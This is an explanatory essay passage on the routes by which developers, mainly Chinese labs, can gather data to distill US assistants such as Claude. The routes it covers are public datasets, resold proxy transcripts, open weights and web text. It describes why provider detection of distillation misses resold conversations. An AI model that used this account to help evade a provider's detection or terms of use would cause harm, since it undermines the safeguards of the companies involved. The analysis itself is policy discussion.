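Access controls only affect answers that a company has not yet sent. Many people already have copies of the public instruction datasets, and the compilers cannot recall them. A developer in Beijing can still train on BELLE, UltraChat or the conversations that people saved to ShareGPT without contacting OpenAI. However, these datasets would teach a new model to respond as ChatGPT did in 2023, including its stock refusals, and would teach it little about how a 2026 assistant handles long tasks with software tools.

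Resold transcripts are a more current source. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought saved Claude conversations from data vendors. Martindale (2026) writes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that buying third-party conversations "remains an elusive vector". Such conversations are hard to flag because Anthropic looks for high volume in a few narrow areas and for repetitive prompts, whereas real customers ask varied questions at irregular times. A proxy service that resells Claude to ordinary users can save every exchange, and nothing in the requests would show that it planned to sell the transcripts. These transcripts also show more of an assistant's general behaviour than programming tasks do.

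Anthropic could reduce this trade by finding and closing the reseller's accounts. It cannot easily do so when the seller is a legitimate customer, such as a company with a Claude-based product and a large archive of conversations. The terms of use may forbid the sale, but the text is hard to trace once the seller removes names and account details.

Open weights give a developer more than outputs alone. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss, so anyone can run it on their own computers, collect as many answers as they like and read the probability it assigns to every word. Account bans and regional blocks don't apply. But gpt-oss is weaker than OpenAI's best models, which matters a great deal for copying skill and much less for copying manner or refusals.

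Chinese models can also pass on what they have learned to other models. Just Security cites research by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, which found that a few Chinese laboratories extract capabilities and others then adopt them through published techniques and open-weight releases. Sanctions on particular companies can't easily prevent that second step. If Kimi did learn some of Claude's habits, a model trained on Kimi's answers could pick up some of them without its developer sending any requests to Anthropic.

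The web is the hardest route to close, because a model can learn from chatbot text there without its developer intending it. A developer could filter out pages that name an American assistant, but most of the chatbot answers that people paste into web pages carry no name. Cutting off access to Claude tomorrow would not remove that text, so the next Chinese base model could still learn Claude's hedges and turns of phrase from it.
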